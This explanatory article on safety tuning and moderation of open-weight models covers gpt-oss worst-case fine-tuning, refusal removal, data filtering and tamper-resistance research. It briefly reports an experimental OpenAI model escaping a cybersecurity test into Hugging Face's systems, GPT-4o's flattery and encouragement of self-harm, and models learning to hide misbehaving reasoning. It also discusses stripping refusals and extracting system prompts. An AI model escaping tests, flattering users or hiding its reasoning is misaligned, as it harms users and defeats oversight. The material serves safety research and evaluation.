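# Safety tuning and external moderation of open-weight frontier language models

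## Open weights, safety tuning and external moderation

An open-weight language model, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4-Pro or Amazon's Ergo, has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and alter. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers that its developer or a partner controls, and outsiders can only send it requests and read the replies. Many of the safeguards that stop a closed model from helping with a cyberattack run on those servers, outside the model, and are not included when a developer publishes weights. Published weights do retain the effects of safety tuning, which is training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. Other safeguards are forms of external moderation, meaning checks outside the weights such as filters, monitoring and hosting rules. For an open model, these depend on whoever runs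 it.

### Weights, training and the word "open"

A language model is a very large calculation that takes in text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The weights are the numbers in that calculation that training sets. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safeguards for open models, models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and developers find that knowledge hard to remove afterwards.

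Training after pretraining shapes how a model uses what it knows: whether it follows instructions, writes code that runs, or declines a request. Two models with the same pretrained base can therefore behave quite differently. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) has the same base as Kimi K3, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, attributes the difference between them mainly to later training.

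Several of the largest open models, including Kimi K3 and Ergo, are mixture-of-experts models. Such a model contains many separate blocks of weights, called "experts", and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters, but only 55 billion (5%) are active for any one token. The router picks 8 of 256 experts, and one shared expert always runs. These figures come from TrustList's *Ergo*, a software directory entry, which also lists the smallest version of the download at 626 gigabytes. The active parameter count largely determines how much computation a reply takes, while the total determines how much memory the machine needs. Few people own a machine that can hold 626 gigabytes of weights, so many users of the biggest open models will reach them through a hosting company, which can add its own filters.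 Other open models are small enough for a personal device, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, and there only the user can check anything.

People often call all these models "open source". Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, calls the label imprecise because developers usually don't release their training data and code. Without those, an outsider can run and modify a model but cannot rebuild it or inspect what went into it. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) instead classifies models by licence. It calls a model "fully open" if the Open Source Initiative has approved its licence, as it has Apache and MIT, and open-weight otherwise. Ergo is open-weight by this test because it uses Amazon's own licence. For safety, it matters most that people can download the weights, because they can then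 alter them whatever the licence permits and whether or not the data is public.

### How safety tuning works

Someone might ask a language model for a program that locks a hospital's files until the hospital pays a ransom. A technician at the hospital might paste in suspicious code from an infected computer and ask what it does. The two requests share most of their vocabulary but have opposite purposes. A model fresh from pretraining has no settled way of handling either one. It continues the text plausibly, which may mean an answer, a lecture or a string of further questions.

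Developers usually begin with supervised examples. People, or another model working under instructions, write good replies to a large set of requests. They refuse the extortionist in a sentence or two, but explain the code to the technician and recommend disconnecting the machine. Training then raises the probability of each token in these replies, much as in pretraining, by adjusting the weights to minimize −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the request and yₜ is the token at position t of the sample reply.

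The model has to generalise from these examples to requests they don't cover, and the mix of examples affects how it does so. If nearly every example that mentions malicious code ends in a refusal, the simplest pattern that fits is to refuse whenever malicious code comes up, so the model turns the technician away (over-refusal). If the harmful examples are all crude and explicit, the model may not recognise the extortionist's request when it is worded more politely or vaguely, and so may answer it (under-refusal).

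In the next stage, the model writes several replies to each request, and human raters or a grading model compare them against a written policy. The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, which assigns a score r(x, y) to any reply y to a request x. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. A common objective is to maximise the average of r(x, y) minus β · KL(π‖π₀), where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model after the supervised stage, KL measures how much the two differ in the replies they favour, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalised. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of better and worse replies.

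The score has to count both helpfulness and safety. Working ransomware would be the highest-scoring reply to the extortionist if only helpfulness counted, while a model scored only on safety would learn to refuse the technician too, because refusing would never lower its score. Even a score that counts both leaves a trade-off. Suppose helping a harmless user earns b points, helping a harmful one loses c points, and refusing earns nothing. If a given kind of request is harmful with probability p, helping earns b(1 − p) − cp on average, which is better than refusing only when p is below b/(b + c). For a developer who weighs a harm nine times as heavily as a benefit, that threshold is one in ten, so the model always refuses a kind of request that is harmless 85 times in 100. Changing b and c can make the model refuse fewer harmless users only by making it help more harmful ones, or the reverse.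 To reduce both errors, the model has to get better at telling the two kinds of user apart, which is often hard from text alone because the technician and the extortionist could paste in the same code.

Both errors occur in practice. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the largest site for downloading open models. Hall reports that Hugging Face first asked commercial American models to analyse the malicious code, but they refused some of the work because of their safety restrictions. Hugging Face then turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Hall does not specify whether the refusals came from tuning or from filters around the models. By contrast, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, reports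 that safeguards barely hindered testers measuring the hacking skills of recent open models for an estimate published in July 2026. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of the short, single-skill tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions), but the testers got past those refusals with little effort.

### What survives when the weights are public

A closed model's developer does not need perfect tuning, because the extortionist's request meets other obstacles. The developer may have left some hazardous material out of the training data. A filter, often a separate guard model that classifies requests and replies, may block the exchange. If the exchange gets through, the developer may detect a pattern by monitoring many conversations and close the account. The developer can also patch a faulty model or take it down.

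| Protection | Around a closed model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Keeps some hazardous knowledge out of the model | Survives, until someone trains the missing material back in |
| Safety tuning | Makes the model decline or answer safely | Survives in the original weights, but users can often remove it easily |
| Input and output filters | Block harmful requests and replies | Lost, unless whoever runs the model adds new ones |
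| Monitoring | Detects misuse across many conversations | Lost on private copies; a host can monitor its own customers |
| Identity checks and account bans | Keep known abusers out | Lost on private copies; a host can ban users from its own service only |
| Patches and withdrawal | Repair or remove a faulty model | Lost; a developer can publish a better version, but old copies keep working |

Developers can ship filters alongside the weights, and Casper and colleagues think this is worth doing, but a user who controls the machine can switch them off. Safety tuning is part of the weights and takes more work to undo, though not necessarily much. Thousands of text models with their refusals trained out are already available for download. According to the survey, enough further training on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make removing them burdensome.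 How burdensome is an open question, which researchers are trying to answer through experiments on filtered data and tamper-resistant training.

Only the measure in the last row of the table has no substitute. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found it excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that by early 2026 had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Casper and colleagues compare the two cases and add that accountability is a problem, because open models tend to pass through many hands, often in several countries, and after a harm it can be hard to establish who introduced the fault.

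### The case for openness and the case against

The benefits of open weights also come from the lack of a central controller. Researchers need the weights to examine a model's internal workings, alter it and repeat one another's experiments. The release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 let independent groups do safety research on a model near the frontier, and AISI's Model Transparency team depends on open weights for some of its work. Closed developers give some outsiders special access, but Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, says they grant it more readily to people studying defence than to academics studying attacks, though both kinds of work are relevant to security.

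Privacy is a second reason. A hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own machines sends no records to anyone else, a benefit that the US telecommunications agency NTIA stressed in its 2024 report on open models. The hospital or firm can also adapt the model to its own work, and AISI notes that no provider can change or retire the model it uses. Amazon (2026) says it published Ergo partly because its customers want this sort of control. Open models can also cost less. On security tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the price at $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

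Another argument for open weights is that they spread power more widely. NTIA argued that they bring groups with less funding into AI development and reduce a few large companies' control of the market. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a similar point to Hall and questions whether so few firms should control the most powerful systems.

Releasing open weights also carries a risk that AISI describes as persistent and irreversible. If a model can give real help with a serious crime, publishing its weights makes that help permanently available to everyone, and a determined user can remove the safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

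Much of the dispute is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. Stoica doubts that restricting American developers would achieve much, since malicious users could get comparable models elsewhere. Hedlin argues that an American ban would let Chinese developers dominate the field, and that the United States should fund safer open models instead. The case against restrictions is persuasive for a model that only matches what people can already download. It is much weaker for the first open model to reach a dangerous level of skill, because no comparable model is yet available, and developers can then cite that model as the baseline for every later release. Developers have no agreed rule for telling the two situations apart. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of practice in Europe, the United States, China and Britain, found large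 differences in safety practice between developers and no common standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly.

### Who makes the leading open models, and how far they trail

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. They include Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, which makes the GLM series, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. Seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites. American developers of open models include Amazon, Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and the startup Thinking Machines, and France has Mistral. In the comparison that Amazon published alongside Ergo, much of it from Amazon's own test runs, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open model on eight of nine public benchmarks. Ergo led on the ninth and on all three of Amazon's private tests.

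*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), an independent comparison dated 3 December 2026, measured how many days open models lag behind closed ones in general skills. It used the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which scores old and new models on a single scale, to find when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368. The open models Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo scored 337 and 323, levels that closed models had first reached 93 and 177 days earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model; Kimi K3.1 Pro's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag at release has not shrunk steadily over the years. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3. Developers may also have stronger closed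 models that they have not released, which would make the true lag longer.

Open models lag further behind closed ones on tests that are kept private. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version of its main index on 27 October, with 60% of the weight on tests with private questions or answers, the gap between the best open and closed models grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had not yet been released, scored 46 against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi led every other model on a test of computer tasks in a terminal, but got 37% on a set of very hard academic questions where Opus got 68%. The models had not changed, so the wider gap mostly reflects what the older index failed to measure. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely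 reason is that developers can train towards a public test, intentionally or not.

For safety, the gap between open and closed models in a dangerous skill is more useful than an average over all skills. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws, where Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a many-step attack on its own. On one network, where the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It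 also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. Barry reached a similar estimate for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model.

AISI sees the gap between open and closed models as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models have a few months to find and fix weaknesses before similar skills become available to anyone, without the same safeguards. Since July, the length of the gap has changed less than the skill level of the best open models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, found that the gap had broadly held, but that the best open model now performed about as well as a closed model from June on three new and better-defended networks.

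## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing the worst case before release

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Fortune (2025) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped the release would put AI in as many hands as possible. According to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, Altman had announced an open model in March, but in July OpenAI postponed it indefinitely over security concerns. Before the release, OpenAI trained private copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, measured what they could do, and used the results as part of its case for release.

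According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 116.8 billion parameters, with 5.1 billion active for each token, and the smaller one has 20.9 billion, with 3.6 billion active. Both are text-only reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. OpenAI stores most of the weights in a compressed form, so the larger model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics card and the smaller one runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. People can therefore run either model without a hosting company. Anyone may use and modify the models under the Apache 2.0 licence and OpenAI's usage policy. OpenAI calls the document a "model card" and not a "system card" because other people will build the systems around the models, and some will need to add safeguards that OpenAI's own products already have.

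### Safety training in the released models

OpenAI first filtered harmful material out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content. It also roughly halved the amount it used of several biology-related datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on the worst-case test, looks for an effect of that cut by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that does about as well on general tests but whose biology data OpenAI had not cut. If the cut had weakened gpt-oss on biology, o4-mini should have done better once both models were trained not to refuse, but it didn't. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the cut did not easily make the model safer, but also that an attacker might gain little by quickly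 putting biology text back. The comparison is loose, since the models differ in other ways and halving the biology data still leaves plenty of it. Controlled experiments such as *Deep Ignorance* are a better guide to what filtering can do.

After pretraining, OpenAI taught the models its content rules through deliberative alignment, a method its researchers introduced in 2024. Deliberative alignment trains a model on the rules themselves, whereas ordinary safety tuning leaves it to infer them from sample replies. Developers give a reasoning model a request and the relevant part of a written policy, and the model produces reasoning that cites the policy, followed by a reply. A grading model that also has the policy discards the poor examples. The developers then delete the policy text from the prompts and fine-tune on the rest, so that the model learns to recall and apply the rules without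 being shown them. Next, in a reinforcement learning stage, a grader with access to the policy scores new replies. Given the hospital technician's suspicious code, a model trained this way might recall that the policy forbids writing malware but permits analysing it, and then help.

OpenAI did not directly train the reasoning of gpt-oss to look acceptable. Its earlier research had found that models trained to avoid "bad thoughts" can learn to hide them and misbehave anyway. Leaving the reasoning alone lets anyone who runs gpt-oss check the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It also means the reasoning can include invented or policy-breaking text, so OpenAI tells developers to filter or summarise it before showing it to users.

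The instruction hierarchy sets whose instructions gpt-oss should follow when they conflict. A company that hosts the model can write a system message, a business that builds an app on the hosted model can add a developer message, and the app's customer types a user message. All three reach the model as one stretch of text. OpenAI labels each message with its role, and it trained the models on conflicting messages to follow the system message over the developer's and the developer's over the user's. If the host's message forbids help with malware and the app's message tells the model to ignore that rule, the model should follow the host's message.

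The training worked less well than in OpenAI's closed models. In one test, the system message forbids a phrase unless a secret condition is met, and the user tries to get the model to produce it anyway. The larger gpt-oss model passed 78% of the time and the smaller one 64%, compared with 92% for o4-mini. When users tried to extract the system message, the larger model kept it secret 83% of the time and o4-mini 99%. OpenAI could not explain the difference, but noted that developers can fine-tune the models to resist the attacks they encounter. A host should not rely on a written instruction alone to restrict what its customers do. Someone who runs a private copy writes the system message, so the hierarchy gives no protection against that person.

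In other respects the released models behaved about as safely as o4-mini. On a hard set of realistic conversations, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe replies 69% of the time on non-violent crime and 82% on violent crime, compared with 66% and 85% for o4-mini. On a set of known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals, gpt-oss-120b replied safely at least 97% of the time in every category.

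### Why OpenAI tested a more dangerous version

Those scores apply only to the weights as OpenAI published them. Wallace and colleagues argue that developers of earlier open models were wrong to report how often the released version refused, because a determined attacker would fine-tune it first. One of their tests shows how misleading this can be. It asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss scores approximately zero because it refuses to answer, so its score doesn't measure what it knows. After OpenAI trained the refusals away and improved the model's biology skills, it scored higher than the experts.

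OpenAI calls its procedure malicious fine-tuning. One part removes refusals, which lowered the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0% without damaging its general abilities. The other part raises the model's skill in a chosen field through more reinforcement learning, with web browsing for biology and a coding environment for cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release the resulting weights, and it described the training only in outline to avoid instructing attackers.

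OpenAI chose the fields from its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it meaningfully increases novices' ability to create known biological threats. OpenAI tested biology and cybersecurity but left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was not close to High there and a modest amount of further training was unlikely to change that.

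Wallace and colleagues also assumed that the attacker would be a technically skilled group with strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars. This group could do a great deal of extra training on gpt-oss but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI used its own best reinforcement learning methods to simulate this attacker.

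OpenAI then compared its altered models with a closed model, to measure absolute risk, and with open models, to measure marginal risk. The closed model was o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker could get from it with jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. The open models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than in its earlier releases because it could do so little about an open model after publishing it.

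### What the altered models could do

Biology was the field in which gpt-oss was strongest. The table covers the four tests that OpenAI ran itself.

| Biology test | Expert score used for comparison | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on creating biological threats | About 20%; gpt-oss scored higher | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
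| Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | 80% for the experts' most common answers; gpt-oss scored lower | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54%; gpt-oss scored lower | Lower | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4%; gpt-oss scored lower | Lower | Clearly better than all three |

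The model was better at answering biology questions than at working out why an experiment had failed. It fell short of the experts on both error-finding tests, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically on faulty procedures. On three of the four tests, an already available open model came close to it. OpenAI did not give those other models the extra training or the same tools, so their worst-case scores would be higher, and gpt-oss would add somewhat less risk than the table suggests.

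SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further automated tests. The altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The claim that gpt-oss stayed below o3 in biology therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's internal tests. However, SecureBio's wider assessment, which included manual testing, also found gpt-oss less reliable than o3. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include, but OpenAI later compared them itself and found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss.

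In cybersecurity the extra training achieved very little. OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles solved by exploiting a flaw to recover hidden text. On the professional-level set, the altered model's improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and it scored 3 percentage points below o3. OpenAI also built five simulated networks that require a longer attack, and no model completed any of them unaided. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways of improving the model's performance, none of which added more than four points. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. A well-funded group might be able to make that many attempts on its own machines, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

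The researchers also examined why the training had helped in biology but not in cybersecurity. Much of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser. In the cybersecurity tests, the original gpt-oss had never refused a task, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and giving up early on approaches that might have worked, and had little to do with security knowledge.

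OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such evidence internally, concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field even after this training. Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk to be small because the release might contribute some new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. They say the findings contributed to the decision to release the model, which was also based on factors the tests did not cover.

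### What outside reviewers asked for

Three outside parties reviewed the method before release: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. METR made 17 of the recommendations, called 6 of them urgent, and published its own account of the process (METR, 2025).

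OpenAI limited METR to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, aimed to draw out more dangerous capability or add tests, and were feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It started with a draft of the paper, a description of the training data and results from o4-mini, the model on which OpenAI had first tried the method. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss after considering the reviewers' comments. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says that this did not alter its conclusions, though it removed a reference to differences between the draft and final papers at OpenAI's request.

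Several of the changes made the test harder to pass. OpenAI added training data on faulty laboratory procedures, created TroubleshootingBench from procedures that are not available online, and reran all the models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA because an earlier version had overstated their performance. It also stated its assumptions about the attacker and separated failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability. It declined a request to use stronger supporting software in every evaluation because it expected little benefit from full reruns. Another reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA because it captures real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it because it provided a safety signal that no other test did.

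METR's main remaining concern was how OpenAI decides that a model has reached High. A model's rating could depend on ProtocolQA alone, because o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on the other three of the four biology tests OpenAI used at the time. METR asked for clear criteria, including which experts a model would have to outperform. That choice can decide the result, as on the test of unwritten know-how, where every model beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none reached the 80% that the experts' most common answers would have earned. OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgement from test results, threat models, available safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them or explain how it had set them. METR counts this recommendation as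 partly addressed and the other five urgent ones as implemented.

### How far the conclusion reaches

To justify a release, a worst-case test has to show that no likely attacker could push the model past the danger threshold, but it measures only how far one team got. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that its cybersecurity results are probably lower bounds, since better software around the model or better ways of drawing out its abilities could raise the scores substantially. Such results can serve as an upper bound on what attackers could achieve only if the testers tried harder, and used better methods, than any attacker will.

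That is plausible for an attacker in 2025 who used similar methods. Few groups could match OpenAI's training methods, the model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, and the additional techniques Wallace and colleagues tried made little difference. Assembling some of the biology data also took more expertise than a novice would have.

The evidence is thinner for attackers who use other methods. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training sets were small and their tools basic. They did not try training the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, which they think might achieve more than reinforcement learning because many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. METR adds that a biology company could retrain gpt-oss on a large scale for its own legitimate work and publish the result for others to build on, a case that OpenAI's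 assumptions exclude. Supporting software will also improve while the weights stay the same. The cybersecurity result looks especially vulnerable to this, since better software could partly make up for the model's poor time management and clumsy use of tools.

The comparison with o3 has a different weakness. Being below o3 was reassuring because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and outsiders cannot check that judgement without the thresholds. If a developer instead treated "weaker than our best closed model" as the standard, the standard would loosen as its closed models improved. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes the company's first model to reach "Critical", the level above High, in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems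 and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An open model could be far weaker than Astra and still be well above the threshold for High.

The comparison with other open models also depends on when it is made. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 were released while OpenAI was still testing, and including them reduced the risk that gpt-oss appeared to add, although gpt-oss itself had not changed. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could take open models to High or Critical without any single large step, so they want developers to consider absolute risk as well. They also expect that even small open models may eventually reach High. They say that continuing to release models safely would then probably require new methods, such as ways to prevent users from training a model for certain tasks, and more investment in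 society's defences.

Later releases have made the decision to release gpt-oss easier to defend, because an attacker choosing an open model in late 2026 has much stronger options, such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. The method is still useful for those models, but their developers could not reuse OpenAI's result and would have to run the test on their own models.

### OpenAI's open models since then

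OpenAI has since released other open-weight models for narrower purposes. In October 2025 it published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of guard models made by training the gpt-oss models to label content under a policy the user supplies. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) relies on the earlier worst-case study instead of a new one, on the grounds that the earlier findings still apply. That is reasonable for dangerous knowledge, because OpenAI started from the same weights and trained them further only for classification.

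In April 2026 OpenAI followed with Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks personal information in text. AlternativeTo's *OpenAI releases Privacy Filter* notes that it can run on a user's own machine, so the sensitive text never has to leave the machine. Because Privacy Filter labels words and does not write replies, a test of whether it helps with weapons or hacking would have little to measure.

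OpenAI does not appear to have released a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss. Its list of releases from 22 September to 4 November 2026 includes several GPT-6 models and an image generator, none described as open-weight. Wallace and colleagues hoped other developers would use their approach as a guide, and Thinking Machines later assessed the added risk of its own open model, Inkling.

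## Deep Ignorance and TamperBench: safeguards meant to survive modification

In OpenAI's worst-case test, further training removed almost all of gpt-oss's refusals. Other researchers have looked for safeguards that would last longer. Some remove hazardous material from the training data, while others train a finished model to stay safe after tampering. The Deep Ignorance experiment (2025) tested data filtering, and TamperBench (2026) tested defences added after pretraining.

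### Why refusals are easy to undo

Safety tuning scores a model on its replies to harmful requests, which doesn't require the model to lose any knowledge. To refuse an extortionist who wants ransomware, the model only has to respond differently once it recognises the request. That takes a much smaller change to the weights than erasing everything pretraining taught it about malicious code. Many developers also penalise the model for drifting too far from its earlier version, which favours small changes. Developers usually want to keep the knowledge anyway, since the model needs it to help a hospital technician with an infected computer.

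Someone who wants to undo the tuning therefore only has to change when the model uses what it already knows about malware, which takes far less data and computing power than teaching it the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues that describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around capabilities that remain in the model. A small amount of relevant training can revive them. A company can also weaken the refusals without noticing when it adapts a model to its own harmless documents.

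### Filtering hazardous biology out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues at AISI, Oxford and the research group EleutherAI tested whether a model that had never learned a subject would be harder to misuse. They trained several models from scratch on differently filtered data and compared the results. They targeted what they call proxy knowledge, which is biology related to biological weapons but not dangerous in itself, and measured it with WMDP-Bio, a public set of expert-written multiple-choice questions. One question asks which viral vector carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene-therapy researcher would also need to know.

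The filter began with a keyword screen. The researchers had a language model read papers on the target topics and list technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. They then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of them, and the researchers kept these without further checks.

A keyword screen makes crude mistakes, and could flag advice to cover your mouth when you cough if the advice mentions pathogens. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, ModernBERT, on about 198,000 labelled documents to estimate the probability that each flagged document contained proxy knowledge. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the researchers had another model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles to help ModernBERT recognise the same knowledge in other forms. They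 set the threshold for removal at a probability of only about 1% because they preferred losing harmless documents to missing hazardous ones. At a threshold of 50%, the filter would have removed less than 1% of the pretraining documents.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a final stage richer in scientific and instructional text. The "strong" filter used the keyword screen alone and discarded everything it flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in pretraining and 9.4% in the final stage. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining but added the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 5.0%. Deep Ignorance also tested using both steps in both stages.

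Using both steps throughout added 0.83% to a model's training computation. About two-thirds of that went on preparing examples for the classifier. A developer has to prepare them only once, whatever the model's size, so filtering might take up an even smaller share of a frontier model's training computation. The figure leaves out the cost of the expert labels, which the researchers took from the makers of WMDP.

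### What the filtered models knew

Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. On the original WMDP-Bio questions, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a version of the test in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others.

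| Filter | Proxy biology, multiple choice | Proxy biology, answers rated separately | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong: keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak: classifier added in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as chance when they rated each answer separately, but stayed above chance on multiple choice, perhaps because some shortcuts remained. General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's gain of nearly two points may be luck, since the researchers trained only one model for each filter.

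The unfiltered model did not know much of this biology either. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it scored 50% on the original questions, and used the rest of their budget for the filtering experiments. Their results show that a filter that takes little compute can keep a small model from learning a subject. But a frontier model trains on far more text and may learn more from each document the filter misses. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

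### How much further training the effect withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on the scientific papers they had used to define the target, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of text.) The filtered models resisted this throughout, and the researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over existing methods.

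Deep Ignorance mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, which had done best in earlier tests of tamper resistance. Circuit breaking trains a finished model so that harmful topics scramble its internal activity, while its activity on harmless text stays the same. Before any tampering, it worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions. However, it quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model further on encyclopedia text unrelated to biology. The same text left the filtered models' scores unchanged, so the models with circuit breaking must have already had the biology knowledge in their weights rather than learned it from the text.

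The one exception to the filtered models' lead came when the researchers interfered with the models' internal activity instead of retraining them. Circuit breaking then held up better on multiple-choice questions, but not when the models rated each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the interference taught the filtered models a general trick for multiple-choice tests. Combining filtering and circuit breaking protected against this kind of interference better than either did alone.

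In a press release from the University of Oxford (2025), Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. Deep Ignorance is more cautious, noting that 10,000 training steps is not much and that anyone equipped to run 100 could run several thousand more at little extra cost. The retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics chips. As with OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, other methods might have achieved more.

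If filtering is a serious obstacle, it is probably because good training material is hard to get. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous documents would probably take more expertise to put together. That difficulty would stop many amateurs but would be less of an obstacle to a state laboratory or a well-funded group with its own biologists. Nobody has measured how much material such a group would need.

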